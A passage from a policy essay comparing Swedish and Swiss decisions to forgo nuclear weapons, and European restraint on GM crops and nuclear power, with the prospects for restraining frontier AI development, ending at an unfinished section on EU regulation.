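OSW calls this a departure from Sweden's anti-nuclear taboo. It expected disarmament to regain some prominence if the left won the September 2026 election, but expected Sweden to keep its part in NATO deterrence either way. The left-wing bloc won more seats but failed to form a government. Cole (2026), in *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power*, reports that Kristersson kept his post, leading a four-party minority government. In their agreement, *En samarbetsregering för tillväxt och välfärd* (Moderaterna, 2026), the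 parties promise that Sweden will be an active and reliable partner in NATO.

Public opinion has moved less than official policy. In January 2026 the polling company Novus found that 68 per cent of Swedes opposed a national nuclear weapon and 17 per cent supported one. The figures were almost the same in 1965, at 69 and 17 per cent, although the two surveys may not have asked the question in the same way. Opposition to American nuclear weapons in Sweden was weaker, with 55 per cent against and 41 per cent in favour.

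Brännlund, Weckman and Lundberg (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Material Age*, analysed a 2022 Swedish survey and found less support for nuclear proliferation among people with postmaterialist values, who care more about self-expression and quality of life than about economic and physical security. These values seemed to matter more than whether a person leaned left or right. A correlation in one survey cannot show that the values cause people to oppose proliferation, but if they do, a lasting sense of danger could weaken that opposition.

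A Swedish bomb would also be hard to build today. The country runs three nuclear power plants and makes fuel assemblies at Västerås, but it does not enrich uranium and lacks other important parts of the fuel cycle. Sweden's refusal to own nuclear weapons has outlasted its neutrality, but it has never been tested without the protection of another country's nuclear weapons. The argument in Dagens Nyheter began from the possibility of losing that protection.

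## Why did Switzerland give up the bomb after its voters had refused to ban it?

Swiss citizens voted on nuclear weapons twice, and both times they sided with the government, which wanted to keep the option open. On 1 April 1962 they rejected a ban by 537,138 votes to 286,895. On 26 May 1963 they rejected, by 451,238 to 274,061, a proposal to require a popular vote before the army could acquire nuclear weapons. Yet in June 1964 the government refused to pay for more than one specialist to work on the subject, and in 1969 Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

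Both votes began as popular initiatives, which let citizens who collect enough signatures force a national vote on a constitutional amendment, even if the government and parliament oppose it. The amendment passes only if it wins a majority of all votes cast and a majority in most of the cantons, the states that make up the federation. Only men could vote in national ballots at the time.

### A secret order and a public declaration

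Switzerland became interested in the bomb as early as Sweden did. In November 1945 the defence minister, Karl Kobelt, called the conference that founded a study commission on atomic energy under the physicist Paul Scherrer. In confidential guidelines of February 1946, quoted in the Swiss National Museum's *The Swiss atomic bomb*, Kobelt told the commission to try to develop a Swiss bomb. But he told parliament that Switzerland had no plans for nuclear arms. *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (Stussi-Lauterburg, 1996), a government historian's account based partly on internal files, calls this a rather liberal reading of the guidelines and adds that admitting the aim would have brought irresistible pressure from abroad.

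Little happened for a decade. Between 1947 and 1951 the commission spent only a little over half of its 18 million francs, much of it looking for uranium. Interest in the bomb revived in the mid-1950s, when army officers were arguing about how to fight a future war. One camp wanted to hold Swiss terrain against an invader. The other wanted a mobile army and a strong air force that could counter-attack, possibly on enemy soil. Nuclear weapons suited the second plan much better. The Soviet army's suppression of the Hungarian uprising in November 1956 made the threat from the east seem more urgent.

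In March 1957 the chief of the general staff, Louis de Montmollin, convened a secret commission on acquiring nuclear weapons. At a meeting that November, the air force commander, Etienne Primault, imagined an aircraft like the French Mirage carrying atomic bombs to Moscow. Montmollin thought the army might have to use nuclear weapons inside Switzerland, even if Swiss civilians suffered considerable harm.

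On 11 July 1958 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, publicly declared that "the army must be given the most effective weapons" to preserve the country's independence and protect its neutrality, and that these included nuclear weapons. The New York Times reported the next day that the Swiss would seek them.

The Federal Council was less determined than its declaration suggested. Minutes of the meeting show that ministers expected opposition in parliament and were unsure whether the project was feasible. In October Rudolf Bindschedler, the foreign ministry's chief lawyer, told the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would acquire nuclear weapons only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain lost their monopoly on them. France ended that monopoly with its first test in February 1960. A month later Montmollin's successor, Jakob Annasohn, asked permission to seek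 offers for nuclear weapons from Washington, London and Moscow, and to propose cooperation on testing to France and Sweden, but the Federal Council refused.

### Neutrality as an argument for and against the bomb

Supporters of a Swiss bomb reasoned that a neutral country has no allies and must defend its territory alone, and that other states will respect its neutrality only if they expect heavy losses from attacking it. If nuclear weapons were becoming ordinary equipment for modern armies, as the Federal Council expected in 1958, a neutral state without them could no longer defend itself properly. Before the 1962 vote, a committee campaigning against the ban told voters that giving up nuclear weapons would undermine Switzerland's armed neutrality and its duties under international law. Many Swiss remembered holding out against Nazi Germany and credited their army with it.

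The Swiss Movement against Atomic Armament also appealed to neutrality, but as a reason to keep away from atomic weapons. In 1958 it began collecting signatures for an amendment to ban their manufacture, import, transit, storage and use.

The constitution requires the government to safeguard neutrality but doesn't define it. The foreign ministry asked lawyers whether neutrality obliged a state to acquire nuclear weapons, and they reached no firm conclusion. A Swiss politician could therefore believe strongly in neutrality and vote either way.

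### What the voters refused

Sixty-five per cent of voters and 18 of the 22 cantons rejected the ban. Alfred Borel, who presented the second initiative to the National Council (the lower house) in December 1962, said that a majority in French- and Italian-speaking Switzerland had voted for the ban. His speech is in the Swiss Parliament's record of the debate, *Ausrüstung der schweizerischen Armee mit Atomwaffen* (1962).

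Swiss voters who disliked nuclear weapons could still refuse to write a permanent ban into the constitution. In its 1961 report on the initiative, the Federal Council had said that Switzerland could not then acquire nuclear weapons on terms compatible with its sovereignty and neutrality, and that no decision was imminent. Similarly, a national vote against banning the training of frontier AI would not show that the country wanted to build it.

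The Social Democratic Party had submitted a milder initiative in July 1959, three months after the Movement handed in its signatures. This initiative would have allowed nuclear weapons if voters approved them first. Swiss citizens could propose constitutional amendments but not ordinary laws, so the party had to invent a compulsory referendum for this one decision.

A committee of the National Council considered a simpler option, which was to amend the military law of 1907 so that citizens could demand a referendum when parliament first decided to buy nuclear weapons. The Social Democrats were ready to withdraw their initiative in return. The committee split 11 to 11 over whether to ask the government to examine the idea, and its chairman, Borel, broke the tie in favour. After receiving the government's report, the committee dropped the idea by 12 votes to 11.

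The Federal Council had argued in that report that voters were badly placed to decide. The report was dated 15 November 1962, when the United States was still blockading Cuba. The Council expected a passionate campaign and said that secrecy made an informed one impossible. If the authorities kept military details from the public, people might reach the wrong decision out of ignorance. If they published the details, a foreign supplier might refuse to deliver the weapons, or an enemy might learn enough to make them less effective. The Council thought parliamentary committees could study the matter calmly, with experience and full information.

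Borel's summary of the debate includes some good replies to objections about secrecy and speed. Voters would decide only whether Switzerland should have nuclear weapons at all, and for that question public facts mattered more than secret ones. Buying the weapons in normal times would take years anyway, and in an emergency the government could use emergency powers. Hayoz, the committee's German-language spokesman, called the argument about emergency powers not quite honest, because it meant promising the people a decision while planning to bypass them. He also thought tactical nuclear weapons might soon be normal equipment for any army and so needed no special procedure.

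In May 1963, 62 per cent of voters rejected the second initiative, a slightly narrower defeat than the first. Stussi-Lauterburg says the 1962 result encouraged the planners, who then began their most intensive work. In the short run, the campaign for a ban helped the weapons programme by giving the army's planners a popular majority to cite.

### The Mirage affair

On 15 November 1963 the planners finished an unsigned, 58-page study of how Switzerland could make its own nuclear weapons. They concluded that a small tactical force was possible. Two weeks later the general staff estimated the cost at 720 million francs over 35 years for bombs using enriched uranium, or 2,100 million over 27 years for plutonium bombs. By May 1964 the general staff's first request was for 50 aircraft bombs of 60 to 100 kilotons each, at least four times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The staff also studied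 testing them in underground caverns where the army could seal off everything within two or three kilometres.

The secrecy troubled some of the people involved. Paul Schmid, the expert who drafted the next steps, said that constantly having to lie went against his character. He and Annasohn agreed that the government could openly admit it was studying the question, since studying it didn't commit Switzerland to anything. The Federal Council did not act on the suggestion.

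On 24 April 1964 Annasohn asked the defence minister, Paul Chaudet, for 20 million francs over three years to look for uranium in Switzerland and to investigate centrifuges, weapon design and testing. On the same day the Federal Council decided to ask parliament for another 576 million francs for 100 Mirage III S fighter jets. Parliament had agreed in 1961 to spend more than 800 million on them.

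Parliament set up the modern Swiss state's first investigating committees. On 1 September they reported that "Parliament was indeed misled" and called for independent checks on military costs and deadlines. Less than two years earlier, the Federal Council had told the country that experts and parliamentary committees could be trusted with weapons decisions because they had all the information. Parliament cut the order from 100 aircraft to 57. Annasohn and Primault lost their posts, and Chaudet resigned in 1966.

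The affair damaged the nuclear plans in several ways. The Mirage was meant to carry the bombs, and planners had hoped that buying it from France would make nuclear cooperation with the French easier. Some of the bomb's most senior supporters were gone. Above all, parliament had no reason to believe another estimate from the defence ministry. The uranium programme was projected to cost 720 million francs, less than the original price of the aircraft, so Switzerland could probably have afforded it, but after the Mirage overrun nobody could be confident that the estimate would hold.

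On 5 June 1964, before the investigators had finished, the Federal Council declined to provide the 20 million francs and allowed the general staff one specialist. It also repeated that nobody was to contact foreign governments on the subject without its permission. Stussi-Lauterburg regards the affair as the decisive turn and thinks work might otherwise have continued along the lines of the 1958 declaration. He is probably right that the studies would have continued, but it is much less certain that they would have led to a bomb, because the same government had already turned down Annasohn's foreign contacts in 1960, before the scandal.

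### From weapons plans to occasional meetings

Events in the nuclear industry made a weapon harder to build. As in Sweden, electricity companies preferred cheap American light-water reactors, and several of them left the Swiss reactor project in 1964. In 1965 Canada cancelled a uranium contract and France broke off talks about supplying uranium, because both wanted the Swiss government to guarantee civilian use. The first power reactor of Swiss design, at Lucens, started up in 1968 and had a partial core meltdown the following year.

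The general staff's plans nevertheless became more ambitious. In 1968 its planners proposed 400 nuclear warheads within fifteen years, at 100 to 175 million francs a year. The plan would have cost at least twice as much as the 1963 programme. The planners also wanted a working group that would grow from 15 to 52 full-time staff. Nello Celio, who had taken over the defence ministry in 1967 and doubted the value of nuclear arms, allowed two or three people to work on the question. He then moved to the finance ministry, where officials refused in 1969 to include 1.5 million francs for uranium centrifuges in the next budget.

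Switzerland signed the NPT on 27 November 1969, the day before West Germany, and ratified it on 9 March 1977. In April 1969, the defence ministry had created a new committee on nuclear questions to preserve a latent capability, meaning enough knowledge for Switzerland to build a weapon if the international situation changed completely, for example if the treaty failed and West Germany acquired the bomb.

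The committee and its scientific advisers cost less than 68,000 francs in total between 1970 and 1972, and the committee met only 27 times in almost twenty years. Its members repeatedly discussed how Switzerland might buy and store natural uranium. None of them mentioned that the state already had five and a half tons of it in a gunpowder factory at Wimmis, although an illustrated magazine had reported this in 1958. During the 1980s they increasingly doubted that their work had a purpose. They finally asked for the committee to be dissolved themselves, and it closed at the end of 1988.

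The Swiss National Museum describes a secret weapons programme that lasted until 1988. The last official body did survive until then, but for two decades its work had consisted of papers and meetings. The museum also concludes that a Swiss bomb was never more than a theoretical possibility, because the country lacked uranium, technology, qualified scientists and money. This complicates the claim that Switzerland renounced the bomb, since what it gave up was a costly project that might or might not have succeeded. Its planners thought they could build a bomb, and the country had an advanced industry and experience with heavy-water reactors, but in 1964 it was further from a weapon than Sweden was.

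### Did a new idea of neutrality close the option?

The political scientist Ursula Jasper argues that Swiss society changed during the 1960s, and that its ideas of defence and neutrality changed with it, until nuclear weapons no longer seemed to fit the country. She rejects the usual explanation, that Switzerland wanted the bomb when it felt threatened and lost interest when it felt safer. Her evidence is the government's public statements on nuclear weapons from 1958 to 1969 and about sixty publications by other groups.

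These statements do show a change. In 1958 the Federal Council presented nuclear weapons as a way to protect neutrality. In 1963, when it recommended the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, it mentioned the danger of fallout to health and Switzerland's humanitarian tradition, although it also noted that the treaty left the country free to arm itself. The defence plan of 1966 gave more weight to protecting civilians, which is hard to reconcile with exploding tactical nuclear weapons on Swiss soil. A year later the foreign minister, Willy Spühler, called nuclear weapons useless even in a local war because they were so destructive. His ministry had come to believe that a neutral country should help ease tension between the superpowers. In 1969 Spühler told a parliamentary committee that Sweden considered signing the NPT the duty of a neutral country.

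Jasper's account includes the Mirage affair, which she thinks weakened confidence in the military generally, so that people stopped accepting the army as the only judge of what kept them safe. This is plausible, but the affair can explain the end of serious weapons work without any change in national identity. Members of parliament were angry about money and about being given false information. They could have believed in heavily armed neutrality and still refused the defence ministry another large project.

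The order of events also fits her argument poorly. The Federal Council refused the 20 million francs in June 1964, and most of the clearest statements of a new neutrality came later. Public statements cannot show whether ministers had already changed their minds in private. The new idea of neutrality better explains why Switzerland signed and kept to the NPT than why it stopped preparing to build a bomb. Sweden's disarmament identity developed in much the same order.

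Paul (2000), in *Power versus Prudence*, gives the main version of the security explanation that Jasper disputes. He argues that states other than the great powers usually forgo nuclear weapons if they are in regions of low or moderate conflict, while states in long-running rivalries tend to acquire them. He also argues that the choice depends on how closely a state's security is tied to that of its allies and adversaries. Sweden and Switzerland are one of the pairs he compares.

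Much of the Swiss record fits his account. Switzerland had no bitter rivalry with a neighbour, relations between the superpowers improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and the West German bomb that worried Swiss planners never appeared. If ministers had expected an attack in 1964, they would surely have found 20 million francs, even if they distrusted the air force's accounting. But security doesn't explain why the programme collapsed when it did. The decision of June 1964 followed a budget scandal, not a sudden fall in the threat. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 damaged Swiss trust in Moscow and in agreements with it, but it didn't revive the weapons plans.

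Pressure from the superpowers mattered most at the end. The Swiss National Museum writes that this pressure obliged Switzerland to sign the NPT. The Swiss foreign ministry feared isolation, and both superpowers had hinted that countries outside the treaty might have trouble buying uranium and nuclear power plants. Swiss industry and the energy ministry favoured signing for the same reason. The Americans had also been uneasy about Swiss plans since 1961, and apparently heard about the 1963 study before it was finished. Stussi-Lauterburg thinks that Washington worried less about Switzerland itself than about the example it would set. None of this explains why the Federal Council cut the project to one specialist five years before Switzerland signed. Foreign pressure led Switzerland to legally renounce an option it had already neglected, so signing the treaty was less voluntary than the decision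 to stop spending.

Cost had its effect through domestic politics. Switzerland could have afforded the 1963 programme, but an aircraft order made parliament lose confidence in the bomb's supporters, who had calculated the programme's cost. A later finance minister was also glad to refuse funding. Domestic politics therefore did restrain Switzerland, but not through the Movement against Atomic Armament, which had campaigned for restraint and lost its vote. The movement may still have helped to make the government cautious, since Stussi-Lauterburg lists the tradition of seeking democratic approval among the things that slowed the programme, but that effect is too small and indirect to measure.

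### The initiative to join the nuclear ban treaty

Swiss voters will have another chance to put a ban on nuclear weapons in their constitution. In December 2025 campaigners submitted 105,674 valid signatures for an initiative that would require Switzerland to join the 2017 UN treaty banning nuclear weapons. Switzerland has no nuclear weapons and the NPT already forbids it to acquire them, so the argument is now about its relations with countries that have them.

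The government has resisted joining the nuclear ban treaty for years. Schepers (2023), in *Switzerland, Nuclear Disarmament and the Origins of the Ban Treaty*, recounts that an official report in 2018 advised against joining immediately and that the Federal Council promised to review the matter later. The Council again decided against joining in 2019 and 2024. On 1 April 2026, 64 years to the day after the first nuclear vote, it recommended that the people and the cantons reject the initiative and offered no counter-proposal.

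The Swiss Federal Council's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Initiative* (2026) explains its objections to joining the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Federal Council considers Swiss membership purely symbolic because neither the nuclear-armed states nor their military allies have joined. It also expects membership to make security cooperation with important partners more difficult, and it objects to the loss of flexibility that a constitutional commitment would bring. Voters in 1962 would have recognized that last objection. The Federal Council says it shares the goal of a world without nuclear weapons but prefers to pursue it through the NPT.

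The Swiss also still disagree about what neutrality means. On 27 September 2026 they voted on a separate proposal, described in the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*, to define the country's neutrality as perpetual and armed. It would have barred most sanctions against countries at war, and cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be. According to *Neutrality* (2026), a statement by the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), 70.15 per cent voted against it. The ministry calls neutrality a means to an end, which leaves the government free to reject the ban treaty for the sake of its security partners. Austria and Ireland, which are also neutral, have joined the treaty.

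## How far does the nuclear comparison carry over to AI?

The Swedish and Swiss governments had to decide to build an atomic bomb and pay for it, because no company was going to build one on its own. Any dispute that delayed the decision therefore also delayed the bomb. Private companies, by contrast, are already developing frontier AI and will continue unless a government stops them. Postponing the decision worked well for opponents of the bomb in Sweden, but postponing a decision on AI would leave companies free to keep developing it.

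### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

For her review of nuclear lessons, Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that was mainly about AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, and made recommendations. Her search terms included "arms control", "nonproliferation", and the names of international bodies, so her search probably favoured work on relations between states.

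Some of the 43 works study the years just before and after the first atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their research on fission secret, and after the war the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation. Other works adapt theories of deterrence or discuss whether AI needs its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The works on domestic regulation draw mostly on civilian nuclear power and other risky industries. They cover who should inspect AI developers, who should pay after a disaster and how companies should report accidents.

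As Hatz describes them, none of the works examines why a country that could have built the bomb decided against it. Domestic politics appears as one of several reasons the Baruch Plan lost support, and one study covers national prestige in the space race.

Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, that it advances much faster and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful. Researchers borrow concepts from nuclear strategy to describe competition over AI, even where the competition works differently. They also use nuclear history to show that governments once took radical proposals seriously, and to identify policies that would fail if applied to AI. This last use depends on the differences between the two technologies.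 If postponement restrained Sweden for reasons that don't apply to AI, a government that wants restraint needs another method.

### Conditions that favoured restraint

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and policy, lists technologies that governments and companies delayed or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He also counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they gave up.

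Maas thinks people underestimate how common such restraint is, because they forget the weapons nobody built or assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. The Swiss National Museum's verdict on the Swiss bomb may be an example. But his list mixes moral objections with cost, bureaucratic quarrels and technical failure, and he admits that the motives are often hard to separate. The list shows that governments do give up promising technologies, but not how often they do so out of caution.

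Countries seem to have found it easier to hold back without an international agreement when development took a long time, the result was uncertain, nobody could make money along the way, a single institution controlled the technology, or the public disliked it. In August 2022 Maas judged that AI had these features weakly or not at all. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later, and AI has since become far more commercial, which strengthens his point about money. His view of public aversion is more open to revision.

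AI was once easier to stop. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. DARPA could make that decision alone because it funded the programme.

| Condition | Sweden and Switzerland | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One state-run programme | Yes | No, several private companies |
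| A clear line between having it and not having it | Mostly, though weapons research blurred it | No, capability rises by degrees |
| No profitable use along the way | Yes for the bomb, no for the reactors | No, companies sell access to their models |
| Years in which to postpone | Yes, about ten in Sweden | Months at most before the technology changes substantially |
| An ally's protection | Swedish commanders believed they had it | No established equivalent |

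State control matters most, because it determines which side benefits from a deadlock. Opponents of the Swedish bomb only had to prevent a majority from forming in support of it. The Swiss government stopped serious weapons work by refusing to pay for it, even though it had won both popular votes on keeping the nuclear option open. A parliament cannot stop an AI company's work this way if it doesn't fund the company. Opponents of frontier AI need a majority to pass a law against certain kinds of training, give an agency the power to enforce it, and defend the law against companies that would lose money.

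The nuclear cases are a better guide when a government is considering paying for a frontier model itself. Such a project needs a budget, a ministry to run it and probably several years of political support, so a divided party or a suspicious finance minister could stop it much as they could stop a nuclear programme.

Most people can tell a nuclear bomb from a research file, but Swedish scientists were still able to do a lot of weapons work under the name of protection research. The boundary is much less clear in AI. A law could forbid training above a certain amount of computing power, but better methods might later produce the same abilities with less. Inspectors would also have to find out what the computers were doing. Some of the works that Hatz reviews suggest controlling advanced chips in the way that nuclear inspectors control uranium and plutonium. Chips are easier to count than software,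 but they aren't radioactive, so hidden chips are harder to detect than hidden nuclear material. And once someone has released a trained model, others can copy it without the chips that produced it.

A country that gives up training frontier models can still use AI. Its hospitals and companies can buy access to foreign models or download free ones. Sweden did something similar when it gave up heavy-water reactors and bought American reactor fuel. This makes giving up training easier, but the country then depends on a supplier that can change its prices or cut off access.

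The bomb earned nothing before it was finished, and Sweden could drop it and keep nuclear electricity by changing the type of reactor. Frontier AI allows no comparable separation, because the general-purpose model that writes a company's software may also be the one that worries the government. Income from selling that model also helps attract money for its successor. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) mentions Anthropic's recent and very successful stock market flotation. Shareholders now have a direct interest in continued AI development that nobody had in a Swedish bomb.

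Swedish officers found it easier to do without nuclear weapons because they believed the United States would help defend Sweden. A middle power might similarly give up frontier AI if an ally promised to share its models and defend it against attacks that used AI. Some proposals in Hatz's review would offer the benefits of AI to countries that accept limits on developing it. But a promise to share AI would be hard to rely on, because the ally could keep its best models to itself. The United States, which has the most to give up, also has no stronger ally to depend on.

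### What happens during a two-year postponement

Sweden could wait to decide whether to build nuclear weapons because the technology changed slowly. It formally deferred the decision for ten years, from the parliamentary vote of July 1958 until it signed the NPT in August 1968. A bomb built to a 1958 design would still have been a formidable weapon in 1968.

AI changes much faster. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon would grow about 100-fold in two years (24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings). The best public models now manage tasks of up to about 27 hours.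 If the trend continued through a two-year postponement, they would manage tasks of about 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

This calculation is only an illustration, because extending the same trend over Sweden's ten years gives 33 doublings, or a factor of about ten billion, which is not credible. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take over each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. A change of that size would put the two-year factor between about 67 and 170. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times longer or shorter.

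The difficulty of a task for AI doesn't rise in proportion to its length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from three-minute tasks to thirty-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress is also uneven. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

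The pace of AI progress may also change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an earlier METR report on Anthropic, according to which capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

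The effect of a postponement depends on what the government postpones. If it delays a decision on whether to restrict AI, companies continue in the meantime, and officials' early draft rules may no longer fit the technology. If it bans training for two years while foreign companies carry on, its own industry falls behind, and demands to lift the ban are likely to grow. A six-month pause would be easier to sustain because it covers fewer than two doublings, but Erlander and the Swedish public took much longer than that to change their minds about the bomb.

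### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published a blog post called "The future of AI is already written". Drago disagrees in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that people can choose which technologies to develop faster. Confident predictions about technology have been wrong before. *The myth of technological inevitability* describes how WIRED magazine presented human cloning as the future in 1997, when Microsoft's technology chief compared opposition to it with racism. But human cloning never had much of a market, so technologies that companies were already selling, or had spent heavily to develop, are a better test of inevitability.

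Genetically modified (GM) crops are one of the closest matches to AI, because companies expected large profits from them and no disaster had discredited them. Global sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. For *Go Mobilize? Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* (2023), Charlie Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours studying the European protests against GM crops and surveyed six historians. In the study, Harrison discloses having joined several AI protests.

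Until the mid-1990s few Europeans took much interest in genetically modified (GM) food. GM crops arrived in March 1996, just as Britain's mad cow disease crisis broke, and in February 1997 scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Newspapers began to write about GM food more often and more critically, although neither event had anything to do with it. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain, from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece.

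Governments and shops both responded. In 1997 several countries banned GM crops that the EU had already approved, helped in some cases by Green parties in government. Friends of the Earth campaigned against supermarkets that sold GM food. The British chain Iceland stopped selling it in March 1998, and other large chains followed by spring 1999. That June, five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, enough to block approvals across the EU for several years. Companies then supported common European rules, even strict ones, because each country had made its own.

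Some protesters destroyed GM crops in field trials to make the experiments more expensive. One British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 for security. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though the ban on new approvals must also have discouraged them. By 2018 European farmers grew less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops, while American farmers grew more than 70 million.

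Public opposition stopped most cultivation of GM crops in Europe and a good deal of research there, even though two of the three leading companies, Syngenta and Aventis, were European. But American companies went on developing the crops and selling them elsewhere, and Europe went on importing GM animal feed. A similar campaign against AI could keep products out of one market without much effect on the most advanced models.

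Harrison also cautions that shoppers lost almost nothing by refusing GM food, which was slightly cheaper to produce but offered them little else, whereas many people use AI every day. Harrison answers that a ban on training new models would leave the existing ones available. This is a good reply for the first year or so of a ban, but it becomes weaker as people in other countries get better models.

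Campaigners against GM food could also put pressure on supermarkets, which could sell ordinary food instead. AI offers no similar target because it is part of thousands of products, many of them free. Its developers have also been willing to lose money for years. Harrison doubted that boycotts could stop AI developers, although public pressure might make them adopt better safety policies. GM crops also had little military importance, so a European minister could ban them without facing the objection that China would get ahead.

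Harrison concluded in 2023 that a pause would be hard to achieve soon, mainly because no governing party supported it. Harrison also estimated that biotechnology companies had probably spent more on lobbying in the late 1990s than AI companies were then spending on AI policy, but expected that to change. The estimate is too old to be much of a guide to AI lobbying now. The biotechnology company Monsanto was worth about $47 billion in today's money, a small fraction of the value of the technology companies already investing in AI in 2023.

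### Nuclear power

A large market rejected GM crops, but nuclear power shows that a country can also hold back an industry in which it leads the world. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarizes case studies by Jeffrey Heninger of nuclear power and two other technologies, one medical and one environmental. Rick Korzekwa and Heninger are colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI.

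American nuclear plants became cheaper as the industry gained experience, until about 1970. Then public opposition grew, regulators demanded more, and costs began to rise. Safety rules eventually made plants about ten times as expensive to build, according to Korzekwa. With fewer orders, engineers had fewer chances to try new designs and learn from them, so the technology stayed expensive. No reactor ordered in the United States after 1978 entered service until 2023. Congress created a regulator rather than banning nuclear power, and utilities gradually stopped ordering plants they no longer expected to pay for themselves.

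Opposition was only one cause of the slowdown in American reactor building. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates hurt projects that took ten years to build. American restraint did not stop the technology in other countries that wanted it. In France, costs also rose after 1970, but much more slowly, and the country went on to build a large fleet of reactors.

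Germany went further and closed plants that were still profitable. After 1998, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens decided to phase out nuclear power gradually. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government let the plants run longer, which would have earned their owners about €73 billion in extra profits. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, large protests broke out in Germany, the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections, and she reversed her policy within months. The last reactors closed in April 2023, despite the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Vattenfall, one of the owners, sought €4.7 billion in compensation.

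Merkel, like Erlander, was a party leader worried about losing power. But she had to shut down existing reactors over their owners' objections, and a limit on frontier AI would require the same kind of decision. She was helped by a recent televised disaster, a well-organised movement with forty years of experience, and the availability of other sources of electricity.

Substitutes also made it easier to restrict chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators that damage the ozone layer. Environmental groups publicised the danger in 1974, and the United States banned most uses in spray cans later that decade. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont came to support international limits, partly because it expected to profit from replacement chemicals. AI companies have no obvious replacement to sell if a government forbids more capable models. They might accept strict safety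 rules that hurt their competitors more, without accepting a halt.

### Research that never got started

Opponents of a technology have succeeded most easily at an early stage. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa estimates that it could be worth between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, yet scientists and activists have prevented most experiments. In 2021 a Harvard team wanted to test equipment in northern Sweden, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected in an open letter, and the team's advisory committee put the test on hold. Such objections can stop a university that depends on its reputation much more easily than a company with billions of dollars invested.

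Scientists had also discouraged work on geoengineering. After the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a prominent paper on it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. A single respected scientist could do a lot to weaken the taboo. Korzekwa acknowledges that it is too late for such a taboo to work in AI research, because many people have already built careers in the field.

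Medicine restrains researchers differently, by requiring ethics boards to approve studies in advance. In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Ethics boards get the blame if a volunteer dies, but not if patients die because a trial was refused. An agency that licensed the training of frontier models might be cautious for the same reason, though Parliament would first have to create it and give it the power to refuse.

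Korzekwa's main doubt about his examples is whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue the technology. Geoengineering would benefit the whole world, but no company could charge the world for it. Faster vaccines would have saved lives without necessarily earning their makers much more. AI companies can capture a good share of their products' value, so they have more reason to resist a limit. This objection applies less to nuclear power, because utilities could sell the electricity, and some lost a great deal of money when governments changed policy.

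The public also doesn't reliably oppose the most dangerous technologies. Korzekwa calls public support for today's nuclear safety rules "gravely mistaken" and thinks opinion is hard to predict or steer. Europeans turned against GM food after two events that had nothing to do with it. If the public turned against AI, it might be just as likely to demand limits on data centres or chatbots in schools as on the training of frontier models.

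Partial success may also be worth less for AI than for these other technologies. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so every plant that protesters prevented reduced the problem they worried about. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, a country that stopped all but one of its laboratories might be hardly safer.

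## Does the European Union's self-image as a regulator restrain its own AI development?

The European Union has one of the world's most detailed laws on frontier AI, but no company at the frontier for that law to restrain. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes common rules for the market shared by the 27 member countries and enforces some of them. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must approve the rules. Many European politicians are proud of this rule-making and see it as their main influence on a technology that American and Chinese companies dominate. Their pride could lead them to hold European developers to limits that other countries reject, and could also lead them to regulate foreign AI while funding European development.

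### Two ideas about European power

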